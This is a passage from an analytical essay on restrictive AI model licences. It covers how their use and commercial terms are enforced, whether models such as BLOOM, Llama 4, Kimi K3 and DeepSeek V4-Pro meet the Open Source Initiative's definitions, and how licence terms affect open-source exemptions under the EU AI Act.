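The strongest defence of these licences is that corporate lawyers make their employers comply. McDuff and colleagues do not measure this in their 2024 paper. They interviewed four people who had released AI projects under such licences, for half an hour each. The interviewees could explain what they hoped the restrictions would achieve, but they were not the people the restrictions were meant to deter.

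The permissive-washing audit gives some reason to doubt that the terms are followed. Jewitt and colleagues checked 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Seven of the 462 had both a licence text and a copyright notice. They conclude that if companies with legal teams can't manage this, individual developers won't either.

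The audit found that companies were careless with notices on models they were giving away, but this doesn't refute the argument about deterrence. A lawyer who never looks at what the research team posts may still read the licence of a model that the company plans to put in a product. SK Telecom, for instance, wrote guides to the licences of BLOOM and Llama 2 for people who wanted to use the models. MiniMax's users complained about the terms of M2.7 for two months, which suggests that they didn't plan to ignore them.

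None of this applies to someone who wants to harass an ex-partner and has no lawyer to consult.

### Commercial terms are easier to police

Commercial terms apply to fewer parties, and many of them advertise what they are doing. A company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to tell customers that it offers the model, so Moonshot can check the large hosts' price lists for sellers without an agreement, and doesn't need to inspect anyone's prompts. These companies also have assets, known addresses and a reason to stay on good terms with a developer whose next model they will want to sell. The agreements Moonshot has signed with hosts are consistent with this, though the hosts may also have wanted technical help and early access.

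The advantage disappears when a commercial term covers private use, as the terms for Devstral 2 and MiniMax M2.7 do. Nobody outside a company would see it run either model on its own machines.

| Term | Who could break it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's agreement for hosts | Model-as-a-service companies in groups earning over $20 million | The model in a public catalogue |
| Kimi K2.5's display clause | Large commercial products | A missing label, if the outsider knows which model is inside |
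| Devstral 2's limit on company size | Anyone who works for a large company | Usually nothing |
| A ban on training other models on outputs | Any developer | Similar writing or behaviour, which has other possible causes |
| Stable Diffusion's ban on harassment | Anyone with a copy | The victim may see the picture, but not which model made it |

The display clause is easier to check than some terms and harder than others. An outsider identified the model behind Cursor's Composer 2 within hours, but only because Cursor had left an internal name exposed. A company that removed the name would be much harder to catch.

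### What nobody has measured

No published study has counted how many hosts above the new revenue thresholds have the agreements they need, and the Queen's University audits could not have done so. The laundering audit treats Hugging Face's "other" tag as no licence, so it would leave a model under Kimi K3's licence out of its count of known licences.

There is also no figure for how many people read a restricted licence before using a model, or how many then changed their plans. Complaints on discussion pages come from people who read the terms and objected to them, but there is no record of companies that quietly chose another model or of people who read the list of forbidden uses and carried on.

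DeepSeek released V3 with use restrictions, then dropped them and released an improved version under the MIT license. A researcher could study how the restrictions affected companies by asking those that considered both versions whether their lawyers had objected to the first and what they did instead. The answers would be imperfect evidence because the second model was also better, but they would come from the people the restrictions are meant to influence.

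Measuring the effect on deliberate misuse would be harder. Comparing misuse rates for a restricted model and an unrestricted one isn't enough, because the models also differ in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues classed 29 percent of the Flux variants they examined as deepfake models, compared with about 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants. They attribute Flux's popularity for this purpose to its better images and easier customisation. If one of the two families had been free of restrictions, a reader might have wrongly attributed the whole difference to the licence. A fair test would need the same model released under two sets of terms, and a way to observe private use.

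## Whether a model with restrictions is open

Developers choose how to label their own models. Mistral called Devstral 2 "open-source" even though its licence gives large companies no rights, while Moonshot calls Kimi K3 only "open weight". Critics of a label usually rely on one of two definitions from the Open Source Initiative. European Union law has its own test, which since August 2025 has affected what some developers must do.

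### The two definitions

The older definition, the Open Source Definition, sets ten conditions for software licences. A licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons", and it must not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. According to the notes in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the condition on fields mainly aims to stop licences from excluding commercial users. That condition therefore rules out both revenue thresholds and bans on use for surveillance.

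Some of the other conditions rule out terms that look harmless. Everyone who receives the program must get the same rights without signing another licence, so a clause that requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with the developer fails. No term may depend on a particular style of interface, which is a problem for Kimi's label because it has to appear on a screen. A licence may warn users about export controls but may not incorporate them, and Llama's use policy incorporates the US arms export rules.

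Requirements to give credit are more compatible with openness. An open licence may even require a modified version to carry a different name, so that users know who is responsible for it. Meta's naming rule, by contrast, requires other people's models to carry Meta's brand.

The Open Source Initiative published the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024 because a licence for source code doesn't cover everything that goes into a model. The definition, as reproduced in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*, requires terms that let people use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. The freedom to study includes inspecting the system's components.

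The developer must also release the weights and the code, including the code used to filter the data and train the model. The definition lets the developer withhold the training data, but requires enough information about it for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2024).

### Four models under the definitions

Each of these models has terms covered earlier, except that DeepSeek V4-Pro's MIT licence has no restrictions to cover.

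| Model | Open Source Definition | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (RAIL) | Fails, because the licence forbids whole fields, such as medical advice | Fails on freedom of use, though BigScience documented the training data in detail |
| Llama 4 | Fails, because of the military ban, the user cap and the exclusion of EU companies | Fails on freedom of use and on information about the data |
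| Kimi K3 | Fails, because large hosts need a separate agreement | Fails at least on use without permission |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (MIT) | The licence passes | Fails on the training data and training code |

Neither BLOOM nor V4-Pro is open source AI, but they fall short for opposite reasons. A researcher who wants to know whether a model picked up an error from its training data will learn more from BLOOM. A hospital that wants to build a triage tool can use V4-Pro without asking its lawyers what "medical advice" means. Knowing that neither model qualifies as open source would not help the hospital much in choosing between them.

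Kimi K3 restricts very few companies, but that doesn't help it meet either definition, because neither exempts clauses that affect only large businesses. Such an exemption would be hard to write because every developer would want to choose its own threshold.

### What weights leave out

In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James makes the case for asking for more than weights. She accepts that open weights have advantages over closed models, because people can run the model locally, choose who hosts it and fine-tune it on private data. But to find out why it produced a particular answer, they also need the training code and the data, or at least a detailed account of the data.

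Her example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. They could do this only because Ai2 had released the full dataset and checkpoints from different stages of training, which an MIT licence on the finished weights would not have provided.

This is a good argument about studying models. Steen-James also writes that open weights limit people's ability to modify a model, which is true but matters less in practice. Cursor turned Kimi K2.5 into a commercial coding model by training it further on its own data. People do need the original data if they want to remove some documents from it and train again, but very few could pay to retrain a model the size of K3.

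The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over software, sets a stricter standard than the Initiative does. FOSS Force quotes the Foundation as saying that a machine-learning application is free only if all its training data and related scripts respect the same four freedoms. A model trained on confidential patient records could hardly meet that standard. The Foundation accepts that such conflicts can be legitimate, and that using a nonfree system might be permissible in some circumstances.

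### Use restrictions and harm

Supporters of RAILs can defend them without claiming that they pass these tests. The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers, says that licences restricting use are not free or open source under the classical definitions. It describes their purpose as protecting users and other people the work affects. A test that considers only users' freedom leaves out people who never agreed to any licence, such as someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

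RedMonk doesn't count OpenRAIL licences as open source but thinks they share many of the values of permissive ones. McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licences forbid unethical uses. A model with such a licence would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called RAILs nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the Foundation's complaint that the licences don't require developers to release the training inputs, settings or source code that users need to control their own computing. The MIT licence doesn't require this either. The Foundation's objection to restricting use is the one that distinguishes RAILs from licences it accepts.

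The Foundation's founder, Richard Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, makes that objection at length. His argument has four parts:

1. Licences rely on the state for enforcement, so a state that tortures people can ignore a clause against torture.
2. People disagree about what is wrong. Stallman would reject a ban on military use, and also an animal rights group's ban on hurting vertebrates.
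3. If every author added restrictions, a system made of hundreds of components would be unusable without checking hundreds of licences, and people would move to proprietary software.
4. Even a clause that worked would give developers power they shouldn't have, as if a company sold pens with conditions about what customers could write.

The first point fits the Chinese military researchers who used Llama despite Meta's ban. The second fits Meta's later decision to let the American military use it, since not everyone shares Meta's view of which armies are acceptable. The third is weaker for AI, because most products use a few models, not hundreds, and standard clauses would reduce the work.

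The pen comparison is the least convincing part of the argument, because some models make people better at breaking into computers and a pen doesn't. Stallman suggests that developers instead leave out features they disapprove of. That works for a text editor, but a language model learns many abilities at once, and users with the weights can often restore one that the developer suppressed. If a developer thinks a model is too dangerous for some of its likely users, withholding the weights is more reliable than removing a feature or adding a licence clause.

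Stallman would leave the rest to the law, and the EU has since acted on one of the worst cases. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), amendments to the AI Act forbid AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems released without reasonable safety measures to prevent this. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban applies to an app's operator whether or not the operator has agreed to Stable Diffusion's licence, but it came more than four years after Stable Diffusion's release. RAIL supporters can fairly say that a licence was the only tool a developer had in the meantime, although the trade in deepfake models suggests that it didn't work very well.

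### Meta's usage and RedMonk's objection

Meta has long called Llama open source. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers benefit because they can fine-tune Llama, run it where they like, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. When the Open Source Initiative published its AI definition that October, Meta replied that there was no single definition of open source AI and that older definitions didn't capture the complexity of current models.

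Most Llama users get the benefits Zuckerberg described. Steen-James attributes the same benefits to open weights, so Meta could claim all of them without calling Llama open source.

The complexity argument also covers only part of the dispute. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* expected the new definition to upset companies that call their models open source without disclosing the training data, and reasonable people disagree about whether disclosure should be required. But the user cap and the military ban have nothing to do with how complicated models are. They would fail the Open Source Definition even if Meta applied them to a spreadsheet program. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which has neither restriction, so a dispute about whether that model is open source would be only about data.

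RedMonk holds that "open source" should not be applied to AI at all, while acknowledging that the industry hasn't reached a consensus. It doesn't argue the point in its licence survey, but the Open Source Definition suggests a reason. The definition requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". For ordinary software, that is the text a programmer wrote, which people can also read and use to rebuild the program. With a model, people modify the weights, but they need the data and the training code to study the model properly or rebuild it.

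A description such as "weights under MIT, training data not released" is more informative than any label and, if RedMonk is right, better. A company can use such a description in its documentation, but it can't avoid the label altogether, because the AI Act gives legal advantages to models under a "free and open-source licence".

### What the label is worth under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video, though a model can meet these criteria and not qualify, or qualify without meeting them. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the duties. The law firm Slaughter and May sets out which ones in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*.

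| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |

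The reasoning is that public weights and documentation already provide much of the transparency the Act is meant to ensure, but reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright. The Initiative refuses the label because of this gap, while the EU grants it but still asks for a summary of the data. The French consultancy inno3 objects in *Open source and AI* that the Act's definition guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical way to reproduce the model, which leaves room for "open washing".

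Models with "systemic risk" get no exemption. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold, but may argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to count. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

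A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses per token, times the number of training tokens. A model that used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 40 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and lose the exemption even under an MIT licence. The label therefore mostly benefits developers of small and medium-sized models and doesn't help developers of the very largest ones.

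The exemption became more important on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

### Which terms lose the exemption

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explains what it expects from a free and open-source licence. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They list four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

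- Limits to non-commercial or research use.
- Bans on distributing the model or its components.
- Restrictions that start at a certain number of users, such as a duty to get an additional licence.
- A requirement to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

The developer also can't charge for access, use, modification or distribution. The Commission counts free use for academics with paid use for commercial or large-scale users as charging. Optional paid services are fine, so DeepSeek can sell access to its own copy of a model and still claim the exemption for the weights. The developer can also require users to give attribution and to share derivatives under the same or comparable terms.

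The guidelines are less clear about use restrictions. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and the terms of distribution. A later one lets developers include "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the final guidelines with an earlier working paper, highlights this allowance. The later paragraph would have no purpose if the earlier one ruled out every safety term, so a narrow safety restriction is probably allowed.

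An access gate can also put a model's exemption at risk. A developer may verify users for safety, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But if users must hand over personal data to get the model, the Commission treats this like payment unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. This could apply to every gate on Hugging Face, because they all collect email addresses. Apertus would have to argue that recording assent to its use policy and contacting users about updates both concern security. On a strict reading, it could lose the exemption for collecting email addresses, which would be an odd result for one of the most thoroughly documented open models.

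### The same four models under the AI Act

| Model | Does the licence qualify? | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Doubtful, because some restrictions are very broad | By 2 August 2027 |
| Llama 4 | No, because of the user cap | By 2 August 2027 |
| Kimi K3 | No, because large hosts need a separate agreement | Already |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes, but the exemption is lost if the model has systemic risk | Already |

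BLOOM and Llama 4 have a later deadline because they came out before August 2025.

BLOOM is the hardest case. Its restriction on predicting whether someone will commit a crime protects fundamental rights and looks like the kind of term the Commission had in mind. Its ban on medical advice is harder to call proportionate because it has no exception for professional supervision. Its ban on breaking any applicable law isn't specific. One clause that fails either test may be enough to disqualify the licence. BigCode's narrower wording for medical advice and asylum decisions would have a better chance of qualifying.

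Llama 4's cap closely matches one of the Commission's own examples. Under the guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU market is not responsible for a model that somebody else brings into it. The duties pass instead to the company that puts the model into a product and sells it there. Meta might try to rely on this rule, but it hasn't excluded the market in the way the guidelines require, because it withholds the licence from European companies while letting Europeans use other companies' products that contain Llama 4.

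Kimi K3's licence fails to qualify as open in the EU because of the agreement for hosts, not the user-interface label. Kimi K2.5's licence requires only the label and might well qualify, even though Willison considers the same wording incompatible with the Open Source Definition. Z.ai could defend GLM-5.3's security review as a safety term, but the revenue threshold would be hard to justify as one.

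If neither K3 nor V4-Pro posed systemic risk, the difference between their licences would mean that Moonshot had to write two sets of documentation and appoint a representative in the EU, while DeepSeek did not. That would be a nuisance for a company of Moonshot's size, but it would cost little compared with a share of Amazon's revenue from K3. The exemption from these requirements is therefore unlikely to persuade a developer to give up hosting fees.

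### Derivatives and the 2026 changes

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's rough test, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Most people who fine-tune or quantize a model use far less than that.

Cursor probably exceeded the Commission's compute threshold when it trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model, so Cursor's own training would have used about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor's developer, Anysphere, offers Composer 2 in the EU, it therefore has duties of its own, though they cover only what it changed and the data it added. It can't claim the open-source exemption because it hasn't released Composer 2's weights, and this would be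 true even if K2.5 had a plain MIT licence.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments lists no change to the open-source exemption. The Commission's AI Office has published answers to common questions, some about open-source models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. A developer may therefore settle the status of a safety clause with the office in private, and other developers with similar clauses might never learn the answer.
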